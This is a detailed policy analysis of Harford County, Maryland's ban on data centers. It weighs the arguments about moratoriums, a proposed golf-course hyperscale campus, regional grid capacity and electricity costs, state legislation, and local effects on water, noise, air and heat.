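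Other critics thought the pauses were too weak. Howard's council amended its bill to let owners change existing or approved data centers, and Liz Walsh cast the only vote against the amendment. She accused Rigby of "diluting one's own bill by your own amendment", Streetcar Suburbs reported. Rigby replied that the change would let small, older facilities upgrade and that Howard had no hyperscale data centers that could benefit.

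The record so far gives some support to the complaint about delay. In Prince George's, County Executive Aisha Braveboy's original pause was supposed to last a few months. She extended it several times so that the council could review the task force's report. Eight months after receiving the report, the council voted for a pause of up to two more years. In Baltimore County, David Marks proposed a six-month extension the day the task force presented its draft. *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026) reported that the council extended the pause by a full year in September. Frederick did adopt rules after its 2023 pause, but then paused again. Brad Young objected that the county had already consulted the public and agreed on regulations.

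Elections account for part of the delay. Marks argued that "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through" a complex issue when new members would take office in December. Howard's council could not change its zoning code until after the November election, so it timed its pause to let the next council finish a budget and then vote on the task force's recommendations. These are sensible reasons to wait, but waiting for them doesn't add to what a county knows about data centers.

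A pause may also be useful simply because it delays projects. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's residential utility customers as People's Counsel, argued that every postponed project gives regulators more time to protect households from the cost of serving data centers. He called moratoriums "useful" because neither the state nor the federal rules were finished (Azha). His argument applies even if the county learns nothing during the pause. Once those protections are in place, the case for waiting weakens and the county has a reason to end the pause.

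Bennett's moratorium would probably have needed an extension as well. Its 180 days would have run out in mid-November, about three weeks before Harford's newly elected council takes over. Howard gave its task force a year, Anne Arundel gave its work group 10 months, and even Harford's warehouse law took six months. Bennett had said he was open to a longer pause, but residents who already distrusted the process would have had to accept that extension from a council about to leave office.

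## The case for allowing data centers under strict standards

Bill Vasilakopoulos and his allies opposed both the pause and the ban. They wanted the county to write standards at once and judge each project against them. If the zoning code already kept new data centers out, as the county said, the council could have written the standards without a pause, because nobody could have built a data center before they passed. A pause was necessary only if an official might interpret the code as allowing data centers.

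But if the county was right that its code did not already allow data centers, adopting standards would also have allowed them in Harford for the first time. Vasilakopoulos was asking for permission as well as rules, so what he wanted to build matters.

### The Mountain Branch proposal

The site was his golf course in Joppa. A photo caption in Bansil's September article calls the plan a hyperscale campus, which suggests it would need about 100 megawatts or more. WCBM reported that Vasilakopoulos called it a "highly engineered, next generation project" that would benefit the county as well as his family. He said it would make its own power, could send new energy to the grid, and would not rely on the public water system or the aquifer.

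Press reports do not give the project's acreage, megawatts, power source or cooling method, and they do not reliably identify the developer. Residents claimed on Facebook that it was CloudHQ, an American data center company, but Oladimeji noted in April that nobody had independently verified this. Councilwoman Nolanda Robert, who had met the developer, did not name the company in her reported remarks. Vasilakopoulos showed the council a website with his plans at the May hearing. The website may include some of these details, but reports of the hearing do not give them or the website's address.

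He does not appear to have filed an application. The county had received no formal proposals for data centers by April, and no later report mentions one. His claim that officials had long known about the project fits Cassilly's account of developers approaching the administration, but Cassilly did not say whether Mountain Branch was one of the projects they discussed.

Without the missing details, nobody could check the promises about power and water. A program for a Maryland Tech Council (2025) data center summit lists gas turbines and small modular reactors (compact nuclear plants) among the options for generating power locally. The two would raise very different concerns for neighbors. A data center can use little water by cooling its equipment with air or with liquid in a sealed loop, but fans and chillers make noise and use electricity.

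Natelli Holdings, a developer in Calvert County, disclosed more. At a public information session, it presented a 133-acre campus with several buildings that could need up to 300 megawatts, The BayNet reported. But even Natelli had not identified the technology company that would take over the site. "What the heck is proprietary about a data center?" asked Valerie Pasch, a nurse who lives in the county, in a Daily Record article (2026). Vasilakopoulos had reason to complain that Harford kept its studies out of the public record, but his neighbors could make a similar complaint about his project.

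### What standards he asked for

In May, Vasilakopoulos asked the council for "real standards" on power, water, noise and the environment, and called them "the difference between panic and policy." "We're not asking for blind trust," he said (WMAR-2 News). The coverage does not mention any specific limits he proposed.

Other counties' rules show what such standards might contain. Calvert County requires a developer to hold a public meeting in the district where it wants to build before the planning commission considers the project. The developer must advertise the meeting in a newspaper for at least two consecutive weeks and give the commission the minutes. Noise from the data center, including its mechanical equipment, must comply with the county's noise ordinance. Montgomery County Council's *ZTA 26-01* (2026), a draft zoning amendment from January, proposed rules for data centers as a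 commercial land use. By the end of the summer, however, Montgomery had barred large data centers until it wrote fuller rules, and Calvert had paused approvals to consider new restrictions.

Vasilakopoulos's list, as WMAR-2 News reported it, left out location, which was the neighbors' first concern. A data center could meet strict limits on noise and water and still be an industrial site across the street from Krissy Flatau's house. A location rule like the one in Baltimore County's draft could have prevented that, but it might also have ruled out Mountain Branch.

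Strict standards could therefore have given the neighbors what they first asked for and left Vasilakopoulos without a project. But because a noise limit still allows some noise, they would not have satisfied everyone who signed the online petition, which rejected any site that affected residents' quality of life even slightly.

### The community benefits agreement

In May, the golf course's general manager presented a community benefits agreement that promised to preserve land, protect taxpayers and provide local jobs. News reports do not say how much land or how many jobs it promised, or who would sign it.

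Such agreements can be large and specific. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* describes a $110 million offer elsewhere in the state that includes a $30 million elementary school and a water reclamation system. In Calvert, Natelli offered to spend $30 million on a park if its project went ahead.

A developer's promise is easier to enforce if someone can check whether the developer has kept it. A promise to open a school by a certain date can be checked, but "taxpayer protection" is too vague to check until the agreement says which costs the developer will cover and up to what amount.

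The promise also has to bind the company that runs the data center. A contract normally binds only those who sign it, and that company may not be the one that owned the land when the county approved the data center. Ellie Langdon (2026), who lives within a mile of the data center proposed in Dickerson, asked Montgomery County whether the site owner's commitments would also apply to the separate company that would manage the data center. The question mattered just as much at Mountain Branch, where a golf course employee presented the agreement and the developer had not come forward. To bind later owners and operators, the county could have required each of them to sign, or recorded the obligations against the property's title.

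Finally, someone needs the right and the practical means to enforce the agreement. The agreement could let the county or a residents' group sue, and require the developer to deposit money in advance. A county can also make the promises conditions of approval and withhold permits until the developer meets them. Harford gave up that leverage when it banned data centers, because it no longer had an approval to offer.

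Even an enforceable agreement might not have changed the neighbors' minds. The petition included the question "at what cost?" about the promised economic progress from data centers. Jobs and tax relief would be spread across the county, but Cornell and Flatau would live beside the buildings. Preserved land could have helped them if it had separated their homes from the data center, but no report gives its planned location.

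### The unions

Ryan Ambrose spoke at the May hearing on behalf of UA Local 486, a Baltimore union of plumbers and steamfitters. Data centers provide work for its members because their cooling systems need extensive pipework. Ambrose said residents' concerns were fair and called for "smart planning and responsible oversight" instead of a permanent ban. He said that if Harford turned data centers away, the jobs and revenue would go "somewhere else, and Harford County loses both" (WMAR-2 News).

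This argument is stronger for revenue than for jobs. If a developer builds in a neighboring county instead, Local 486's members may still get the work, and Harford residents can commute to it, but the property taxes would go to the other county. The greater danger for the union is that so many counties refuse data centers that developers leave the region.

That helps explain why the union has fought restrictions beyond Harford. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists testimony from Local 486 against House Bill 120, a proposed statewide moratorium on new data centers. Jason Ascher, political director of the Mid-Atlantic Pipe Trades Association, also opposed the bill, calling it a "categorical prohibition". His association represents more than 10,500 workers in Maryland and nearby states, and Local 486 has a seat on its board.

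The pipe trades unions have also put political pressure on supporters of such restrictions. After New Jersey congressman Frank Pallone endorsed a national moratorium on July 1, the UA, Local 486's parent union, urged members to fight opposition to data centers at every level of government (*Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds*, 2026). In August, *Defending data centers, Hogan goes to college* (Condon and Ford, 2026) reported that Steamfitters Local 602, another UA local in Maryland, had told candidates who opposed data centers not to expect its money or support.

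Ambrose's call for oversight is harder to reconcile with the association's position on another state bill. Ascher opposed Senate Bill 116, which called for an analysis of data centers' impact, information a county would want before writing standards. Local 486 may have disagreed with the association, but residents could reasonably ask how much oversight the unions would accept.

At the June hearing, residents replied that the construction work might not last or go to local firms, and that Harford was doing well without data centers. The Maryland Tech Council's *THE OPPORTUNITY*, a page promoting the industry, describes construction jobs that often last five years, which is long for a steamfitter's job but much shorter than the time neighbors would have to live with the buildings.

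### The Maryland Tech Council

The Maryland Tech Council, the trade group that presented to the county council in April, represents technology and life sciences companies. It told state legislators that it had more than 800 members and was the state's largest association of technology companies (Maryland Tech Council, 2026). It also works closely with businesses that would profit from data centers. Speakers listed for its 2025 summit came from Rowan Digital Infrastructure, a data center developer, and from the power companies Constellation and Pepco Holdings.

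Its chief executive, Kelly Schulz, answered the county council's questions in April and said the group wanted to see how there could be "a co-existence between an industry and a community" (WMAR-2 News). After the June vote, the group called the ban "vague" and "legally dubious" and described it as a lost economic opportunity. It said the county should have regulated the industry on its own reasonable terms, and that the council had consistently ignored evidence that many concerns about data centers were "misunderstood or vastly overstated" (WMAR-2 News).

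On a page about common myths, the Maryland Tech Council compares the water use of data centers that need water to that of a golf course. If that is right, replacing the Mountain Branch golf course with a data center might not have increased water use much, even if Vasilakopoulos's plan to avoid public water and the aquifer had failed. But data centers vary widely in size and cooling, so the county would have needed water-use figures for this one.

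The group also argues that neighbors will rarely hear or smell diesel generators, because data centers almost always run on grid power and test their backup generators for only a few hours a year. That may reassure people near an ordinary data center, but the campus Vasilakopoulos proposed would make its own power, so it would have to run its generating equipment whenever it was not using the grid. The noise and pollution would depend on the technology, which the press reports do not identify.

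Opponents were unconvinced, and speakers in June raised concerns about water use, higher temperatures and electricity bills, CBS News reported. Taylor Frazier McCollum, the campaigner from Prince George's County, worried about gas plants restarting to supply data centers. The Tech Council's complaint that Harford ignored the facts is hard to assess. The county council heard the group's presentation, but that does not show how seriously members considered it.

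In August the Tech Council told Nachman that local governments had a responsibility to examine how data centers fit into their communities, and warned against adopting broad policies "before the facts are fully examined". Supporters of a pause could agree with both statements, but they disagreed with the group's argument in Howard County that developers should be able to file applications during that examination.

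### Limits on hyperscale sites only

Some people at the hearings defended data centers in general, saying that the need for them was inevitable and that developers could reduce the environmental harm, according to Baltimore Fishbowl. One speaker pointed out in June that television passes through a data center at some point. This is a good argument against banning every kind of data center, but it doesn't show that Harford needs a hyperscale campus, since its residents already use data centers elsewhere.

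State Senator J.B. Jennings and Jimmy Paquette took a position between the two sides. WMAR-2 News described Jennings as one of those who favored limits but feared that the bill's wording was too broad. He predicted that the council would "have to come back and open this thing up". Paquette proposed wording that would exempt small telecommunications sites. He said that the one on Carsins Run Road had caused no problems and that the worry was hyperscale data centers.

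Both criticized the bill, but neither helped Vasilakopoulos much. A ban limited to hyperscale data centers would still have covered his campus as Bansil's article describes it. The Tech Council agreed that the bill was vague, but it wanted rules that would let the industry build.

Council members left any rewording for later, which spared residents further delay but risked covering facilities that nobody at the hearing had complained about. A narrower ban would also need careful drafting. If it limited the size of each building, for instance, a developer could put several smaller buildings on one site, so the limit would have to apply to the whole site.

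### The proposal since June

Vasilakopoulos's last reported public statement on the ban was his June letter to officials. Later coverage does not appear to show whether he has given up the project, challenged the ban or found another use for the land. The caption in Bansil's September article still described the campus as one the golf course's owner "has proposed". The current law bars him from building it, whatever standards he offers to meet.

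## Whether the grid could serve a data center, and who would pay

Cassilly rejected a pause because, he said, Harford lacked the electricity for a hyperscale data center and residents would pay for any attempt to supply one. Either claim could be true without the other. There might be enough power, but at a cost that falls on everyone, or a developer might offer to pay in full for power that the region doesn't have. Both claims also concern the wider region, because Harford's homes and businesses get their electricity through a market that covers 13 states.

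### The 100,000-homes comparison

Steven Overbay, the county official, compared one hyperscale data center's power use with that of all Harford's households, about 100,000. An average home uses roughly 1.2 kilowatts if its consumption is spread evenly over the year, or about 10,500 kilowatt-hours annually. A hundred thousand such homes use 120 megawatts. (Counting 750 to 800 homes per megawatt gives a slightly higher figure, 125 to 133.)

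Overbay's comparison is therefore reasonable for a hyperscale data center, and some Maryland proposals have been much larger. The plan for the former Landover Mall in Prince George's County called for 820 megawatts, enough for about 680,000 homes. The Calvert Cliffs plan in southern Maryland called for 500 megawatts, enough for about 415,000 homes.

Overbay added that one facility "could double the county's residential electricity demand", CBS News reported. That is correct for a 120-megawatt data center, but residential demand excludes the electricity that Harford's businesses, schools and government sites use. If households account for half of the county's consumption, a data center of that size would raise the total by half, and one the size of the Landover plan would more than quadruple the total.

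The comparison also uses average demand, while utilities build the grid for the hours of highest demand. On a hot afternoon, homes use much more power than their yearly average because their air conditioners are running. A data center's demand is much steadier, so a 120-megawatt data center would put less strain on the grid at peak hours than another 100,000 homes.

### Whether there is enough power

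A data center needs power plants to generate its electricity and wires to carry it to the site. The supply of power plants is regional. PJM operates the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including Maryland. It holds capacity auctions, in which plant owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. PJM pays them for this availability, and separately for any electricity they generate.

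PJM announced on July 14, 2026, that it had bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity in its latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028. Even with the capacity that some utilities arrange for themselves, PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed (PJM 2026). The previous auction, in December 2025, left it 6,517 megawatts short. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* blamed that shortfall on a surge in data center demand and global supply chain problems.

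Developers are adding little new supply. Only about 525 megawatts of the capacity in the July auction came from new plants or upgrades to old ones, Utility Dive reported, and the Landover data center alone could use more than that.

PJM can fall short of its capacity target and still have electricity for another customer. The target is 20% more capacity than expected peak demand, a margin meant to limit shortages to about one in ten years. In the December auction, PJM got 14.4%. The smaller margin makes shortages more likely when a heat wave coincides with plant breakdowns. A 120-megawatt data center would have increased the July shortfall by less than 2%.

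Cassilly was therefore right that power is scarce, but the shortage is regional. Any limits specific to Harford would be in its local lines and substations. Baltimore Gas and Electric (BGE), the utility that serves most of the county, would have to work out how much those near Joppa could carry and what it would need to build. No such assessment appears to be public. The regional shortage is a good reason to be cautious about hyperscale data centers anywhere in PJM's territory, but it does not show that Harford is a worse place for one than other counties.

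### How a data center can raise other people's bills

Average residential electricity prices in Maryland rose about 18% between October 2024 and October 2025, according to federal figures that Borgula reported for Baltimore Fishbowl. Data centers are one of several causes. They can affect what other customers pay through the prices of energy and capacity, the cost of long-distance transmission lines, and the local utility's charges.

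**Wholesale energy.** PJM uses the cheapest available power plants first. The most expensive plant it needs generally sets the price for all of them, so a large new customer can raise the price of every megawatt-hour if serving it requires a costlier plant. If the power lines into an area are full, PJM must use more expensive plants nearby, and prices rise more there.

Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, broke down the $8.9 billion rise in energy costs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Charges that apply when PJM cannot keep the flow on a line within its limits accounted for 43% of the increase, and natural gas for 22%. Data centers can contribute to both by overloading lines and increasing the demand for gas, but so can other customers, and the breakdown does not separate their effects.

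**Capacity.** Data centers' effect on capacity costs is easier to measure. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay for capacity according to their customers' demand at peak times, and they pass on the cost. When expected demand grows faster than supply, the price set at auction rises for all of them. The table gives the regional price in each of the last five auctions, from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and each auction's total cost.

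| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A kilowatt of capacity cost about $11 a year at the 2024 price and costs about $119 at the 2028 price. The total in the table overstates what customers will pay at the auction price, because some suppliers own power plants or have fixed their costs in contracts.

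Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's total cost, or 38.2%, to data centers. Without them the auction would have cost about $10.1 billion, so they raised the cost by more than 60% (Carrier Management, 2026). The monitor attributed $29.4 billion of the total cost of the last four auctions, or 46.2%, to data centers. These figures include data centers that utilities expect as well as those already running, so households may pay more because of data centers that are never built.

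The monitor wants PJM to buy capacity for data centers in a separate auction, so that they stop raising the price for everyone else. So far, a price cap has limited the increase. The July price reached the cap, and Power Magazine reported that without it the price would have been $554.72, adding about $13.3 billion to the cost.

Because the price was already at the cap, one more data center would have worsened the shortage but could not have raised the price. PJM now proposes to address the shortage with an extra purchase of power, known as a reliability backstop. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which David Lapp runs, says the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). The agency asked state regulators to keep those costs off ordinary customers' bills. It also asked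 them to stop utilities from sending forecasts of data center growth to PJM unless the forecasts met certain requirements (Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), in *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*).

Customers may have to help pay for new high-voltage lines that serve data centers, even when the lines are hundreds of miles away. In its last three rounds of planning, PJM approved $22 billion of projects mainly to serve data centers, according to a letter from Maryland's Democratic members of Congress reproduced in Country 102.9 WKIK's *Maryland Democrats Urge FERC to Protect Marylanders from Rising Electricity Costs*. PJM assigned about $2 billion of that to Maryland, although the data centers are in other states. The members estimated that an average residential customer would pay about $345 over ten years.

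The legislators were supporting a complaint in which the People's Counsel asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM, for new rules on who pays for transmission lines (Howland 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). Maryland's regulators cannot charge a data center in Virginia for a line that serves it.

**Local utility charges.** A hyperscale site may also need its own substation and new local lines. The data center could pay for these itself, or the utility could spread the cost across all its customers, who would have to keep paying even if the data center closed early or used less power than its developer predicted.

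### The argument that data centers lower prices

A large customer can also reduce other people's bills. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so if the grid has spare capacity, a new customer can share that cost without adding much to it. The Maryland Tech Council makes this argument, citing research in which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that average electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, had fallen in the states where demand grew most.

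The laboratory's result did not hold in the PJM region, however, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3. The review also describes a Georgia Tech working paper, which found that retail rates rose slightly, on average, after a county got its first data center. That paper covered only some US counties, and E3 thought more research was needed to judge the effects of today's large data center clusters.

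PJM's shortage is a likely reason for the difference, because sharing the cost of existing plants among more customers saves money only while there are enough plants. The Tech Council's argument is therefore a poor way to predict how another hyperscale data center would affect Maryland bills now. It could become true of Maryland again if supply caught up, or if data centers paid for the plants and lines they needed.

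Data centers do not explain the whole increase, though. In December, *Energy supply shortfall, data center growth drive Maryland utility cost discussion* (Ceryanek, 2026) quoted a utility executive who blamed the region's shrinking power supply. Cassilly's complaint about Maryland's energy policies is also about supply. Even if he is right, those policies affect how hard it is to serve any new customer, including homes and factories.

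### What a county ban changes

Harford's ban does not protect its residents from the cost of data centers elsewhere. From January through July 2026, capacity charges attributed to existing and expected data centers accounted for $10.48 of the wholesale cost of each megawatt-hour in PJM's region (Utility Dive (2026)). For a home with average consumption, that would be about $9 a month if suppliers passed it on evenly. The $345 estimate for transmission adds almost $3 a month. By these rough estimates, a household in a county with no hyperscale data center may already be paying about $12 a month for data centers.

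The ban would reduce these regional costs only if it reduced the number of data centers in the region. If a developer who is turned away from Joppa builds the same 120-megawatt facility in Pennsylvania, PJM needs just as much capacity. Even if the developer drops the project, the effect on Harford's bills is likely to be small. The peak demand that PJM forecast for its latest auction was about 2,000 megawatts higher than for the previous one, and one 120-megawatt facility equals 6% of that increase.

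When the power lines into an area are full, adding a data center there can cost residents more than adding one outside the area. In PJM's 2024 auction, the price in the BGE zone was $466.35 per megawatt-day, compared with a regional price of $269.92 (Utility Dive (2025)). The July 2026 price was the same across the region, but the difference could return.

A county ban also avoids the cost of connecting a data center in Harford. But BGE's territory extends well beyond the county, and its customers generally pay the same rates for local delivery wherever they live. If BGE spread the cost of new substations across all its customers, Harford's residents would help pay for one that served a data center elsewhere in the territory, just as people in Baltimore would help pay for one in Joppa. The ban surely prevents the construction of equipment to serve a data center in Harford, such as a substation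 beside the golf course and the lines leading to it.

There appears to be no public estimate of the connection cost at Mountain Branch, so nobody can compare what the ban saves with the roughly $12 that residents may pay anyway. Overbay's warning that a data center would send bills "even higher" is plausible given the regional shortage, but he described only the effect of building one in Harford. To judge a ban, the council also needed to know how the same bills would change if the developer built elsewhere.

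Bans or delays in many counties could together have a larger effect. The delay would also give regulators the time Lapp wanted them to have. But delay also gives developers a reason to move to states that welcome data centers, and Maryland cannot make data centers there pay for the lines they need.

### A data center with its own power plant

Vasilakopoulos responded to the shortage by saying that his project would generate its own electricity and could send some to the grid. If it never used the grid, it would not need PJM's capacity or new transmission lines, and Cassilly's main argument would not apply to it. The main difficulty is what happens when a generator stops.

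Suppose a 120-megawatt data center has four 30-megawatt generators. They can supply it only while all four are running, so the owner needs at least a fifth generator to cover repairs and breakdowns. The owner could use the grid as a backup instead. BGE would then need lines that could carry 120 megawatts, even if the data center rarely used them. PJM would also need enough power plants to supply the data center whenever its generators failed, even during a heat wave.

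A contract could reduce that cost by requiring the data center to shut down or run its own generators whenever the grid was short of power. PJM is preparing a similar approach, called "connect and manage". It would let data centers connect before the region had enough capacity for them if they agreed to cut their grid use during shortages. A developer who promised to be self-sufficient could back that promise by accepting such a condition.

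The effects on neighbors would depend on the fuel. Gas turbines would need a reliable gas supply, perhaps a new pipeline. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating 120 megawatts all year would produce around 420,000 tons. The turbines would also emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, close to people's homes. Households would avoid some grid costs, but the data center would still compete with the region's other power plants for gas.

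A small modular reactor would emit no carbon dioxide while running, but it would need a federal license and a plan for storing used fuel. Solar panels in Maryland produce, on average, about a fifth of their maximum output, so matching 120 megawatts of continuous demand would take 600 megawatts of panels. These would cover several thousand acres, far more than a golf course, and need large batteries for the night. Some residents already opposed both solar farms and battery storage.

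Surplus power from the data center would help other customers most when PJM is short of power. That is often on hot afternoons, when the data center's cooling systems would also use the most electricity, so it might have less to spare. Vasilakopoulos's offer is a reason to examine his project separately from one that depends on the grid, but it might not ease the shortage.

### The Utility RELIEF Act

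While Harford debated its ban, the state changed what large electricity customers must pay. Governor Wes Moore signed the Utility RELIEF Act on May 12, 2026, the day Cassilly's bill went before the county council. Many of the act's provisions took effect immediately and others on July 1, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (*2026 Utility RELIEF Act*, 2026).

The act extends a 2025 law that created a special tariff, or schedule of charges, for very large customers. The tariff is meant to make data centers cover the costs they cause on the grid. The 2025 law applied to customers that needed at least 100 megawatts and used at least 80% of their maximum on average. The new act lowers those thresholds to 25 megawatts and 60%, according to *Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026*, a guide from the climate advocacy group CCAN Action Fund. Any hyperscale data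 center in Harford would easily pass the size threshold. MCCC's *2026 end of session report* (2026), from Montgomery County's chamber of commerce, seems to give the usage threshold as 75%, which could matter for a data center that often runs well below its maximum.

Data centers must also register with the state and pay a fee of $1,000 per megawatt, or $120,000 for a 120-megawatt facility. Projects that supply their own clean energy can get a faster review and other incentives. The Daily Record reported that the act calls on data centers to upgrade their own infrastructure so they do not overburden the grid.

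These rules partly support Tom Sadowski's assurance in April that data centers would have to provide their own power and could not leave other customers worse off. But the chamber's summary describes incentives for projects that supply their own clean power, which would make little sense if every data center already had to do so. The tariff is meant to keep other customers from being left worse off, but whether it does depends on the charges that the Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, approves and on what a data center still owes if it uses less power than planned.

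The act weakens the argument for a ban based on local grid costs, because a data center in Harford would have to pay many of those costs. It does little about PJM's regional charges. Harford's households might even pay less if a developer that would build somewhere in the region anyway built in Maryland under the new tariff rather than in a state with weaker rules. This would not hold if the lines into the BGE zone were full, or if the tariff failed to cover the cost of the connection.

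According to an industry account (Maryland Tech Council, 2026), the act's reporting rules also protect developers' confidential information, and a separate bill with broader disclosure requirements failed. A county may therefore still find it hard to learn what a proposed data center would need. Moore signed an executive order on data center development in September, but it does not change the shortage of power plants.

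### The state's impact study

The state ordered a study that should have answered some of these questions. Moore vetoed Senate Bill 116, which required the study, but the legislature overrode him in a special session in December 2025, according to States Newsroom's *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland*.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025) divided a study of data centers' effects among three institutions. The Maryland Energy Administration was to study energy, the Department of the Environment was to study the environment, and the University of Maryland's business school was to study the economy. The Department of Legislative Services was to combine their work into one report for the governor and the legislature by September 1, 2026. Analysts expected the study to cost up to $502,000.

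Several counties, including Frederick, were waiting for the results. As of early December, neither the final report nor any coverage of its findings appears to be public. It is unclear whether the agencies missed the deadline or delivered a report that has not circulated. Without known findings on the grid or electricity bills, Cassilly's claims cannot be compared with the agencies' conclusions. The most likely place to find out what happened is the paper on data centers in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Issue Papers* (2026), a volume prepared in December for the coming legislative session.

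The study was to cover data center development across Maryland. It could have provided estimates of regional costs and a method for the county to calculate its own, but it would not have replaced a local assessment, because a statewide average cannot show how much power the lines near Joppa can carry.

### The evidence that would settle the question

BGE could resolve much of the dispute over supply by publishing how many megawatts it could deliver near Mountain Branch on the hottest days, what upgrades a larger connection would need, and how long they would take. Harford could ask for this information even with the ban in place. If supplying 120 megawatts would take ten years and several new lines, Cassilly's refusal to wait for a study would look sensible, but his claim that the county lacked the electrical capability would be hard to defend if modest upgrades at the developer's expense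 were enough.

Estimating the effect on bills requires comparing three cases: a data center in Harford, the same data center elsewhere in PJM's region, and no data center at all. Each case would need estimates of energy, capacity, transmission and local delivery costs, and what the data center would pay toward them under the new tariff. Consultants already do part of this analysis. For example, E3's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) examines how data centers use the grid, what it costs to serve them and how much revenue they bring in.

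Vasilakopoulos could supply the rest by disclosing his project's maximum demand, what generators and fuel it would use, and whether it would shut down when the grid ran short of power. The county could publish the research it says it has done. If that research includes a capacity figure from BGE, Cassilly had the evidence for his main argument before the vote.

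## What a data center would cost and pay its neighbors

A data center can raise electricity bills hundreds of miles away, but its noise and exhaust affect mainly the people nearby. Its property tax goes to the county, which spends the money on everyone. Even a data center that paid all its own power costs could therefore make Harford richer and still leave Bryan Cornell and Krissy Flatau worse off.

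Maryland's impact study had to cover local revenue and jobs as well as the environment (Maryland General Assembly), but its findings do not appear to be public. The closest independent evidence is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the research staff of Virginia's legislature. Most of Virginia's data centers are in suburbs and draw power from the grid, whereas Mountain Branch is beside farmland and Vasilakopoulos proposed generating power on site.

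### Water

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data center's water use depends mainly on how it removes that heat. Evaporative cooling needs a constant supply of water to replace what evaporates, while air cooling and sealed liquid loops need very little.

Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt data center cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore need roughly a million gallons of water on a hot day, enough to supply more than 3,000 homes. It would need less in cool weather, when outside air can provide some of the cooling.

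JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues that data centers account for a small share of water consumption, which is true nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, a tiny part of the country's total. But one of the few heavy users could still strain a nearby well or stream.

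The Virginia result applies to Joppa only if the cooling is similar. Vasilakopoulos promised to use neither public water nor the aquifer, which would leave him with air cooling, a sealed loop, or another source such as a stream or treated wastewater. A gas plant on the site might also need cooling water. Harford could have tested the promise by asking for the campus's daily water use, including the power plant's, in the hottest week of the year.

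### Noise

The noise comes mostly from fans and chillers, which run day and night. JLARC found that data center noise was generally too quiet to damage hearing and rarely broke local noise rules, but that the constant sound bothered some nearby residents. Residents can therefore have a real complaint even when a data center follows those rules.

Maryland's noise standard allows 65 decibels at a home by day and 55 at night, with a limit 5 decibels lower for prominent tones such as a hum. A quiet rural night might measure 35 decibels. People hear an increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so a steady noise at the legal limit of 55 would sound about four times as loud as a quiet night.

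A data center's noise fades slowly with distance. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center produced 55 decibels at 750 feet, the buffer in Baltimore County's draft rules, it would produce about 49 at 1,500 feet and 43 at 3,000. It could still be audible a mile away on a calm night. Hills, trees, walls and wind would change these figures.

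Evidence from northern Virginia may understate the noise problem at a rural site, because traffic and aircraft cover some of the noise in Loudoun County and a farm has less to cover it. Nobody appears to have published a noise survey for Mountain Branch. A week of overnight measurements at the nearest houses would show how quiet the area is, and the county could have set a limit relative to that background level instead of relying on the state's figure.

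### Exhaust from generators

Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. The developer Aligned Data Centers wanted 168 of them for a project in Frederick County and dropped the project after state regulators refused, The Banner reported. Governor Moore then signed a 2024 law that loosened the rules for backup generators.

The Maryland Tech Council's reassurance that operators test each generator for only a few hours a year is weaker for sites with many generators, because the hours add up. If Aligned had tested each of its 168 generators for six hours a year, one at a time, a generator would have been running for about 1,000 hours a year, or nearly three hours a day on average. For a 100-megawatt site with 40 generators, the total would be about 240 hours a year.

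JLARC concluded that Virginia's generators ran rarely and contributed only a small part of regional air pollution. But *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that they would cause about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year and $220 million to $300 million in health costs, spread over several states. The paper assumed that the generators emitted 10% of what their permits allowed, then used a screening model from the Environmental Protection Agency to estimate the pollution's spread and health effects.

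The two findings are compatible, because a small addition to the air that millions of people breathe can do considerable harm in total. But the estimate of that harm comes from a model, not patients' records, and covers a whole state's generators. One site in Joppa would add a small fraction of the total. Neither study measured what someone living across the street would breathe on a day when generators are tested, which is what Flatau would want to know.

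Backup generators may also be the wrong comparison for Mountain Branch, since the campus was meant to generate its own power. If it used gas turbines, a better comparison would be Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI ran them beside its data center. The NAACP's *The People's Report* (2026), a critical response to the Prince George's County task force, uses Memphis as a case study.

### Heat

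At the June hearing, speakers worried that a data center would raise local temperatures. News coverage appears to include no figure or study for the claim, but physics allows a rough estimate of the effect.

A 100-megawatt data center releases about 100 megawatts of heat. Spread over a 100-acre site, that is almost 250 watts per square meter, more than Maryland's year-round average sunshine, nights included. Over a circle a mile in radius, it is about 12 watts per square meter, or around 7% of the sunshine. Warming is likely next to the cooling equipment, but it should weaken quickly with distance as the wind mixes the air. An on-site gas plant could roughly double the heat.

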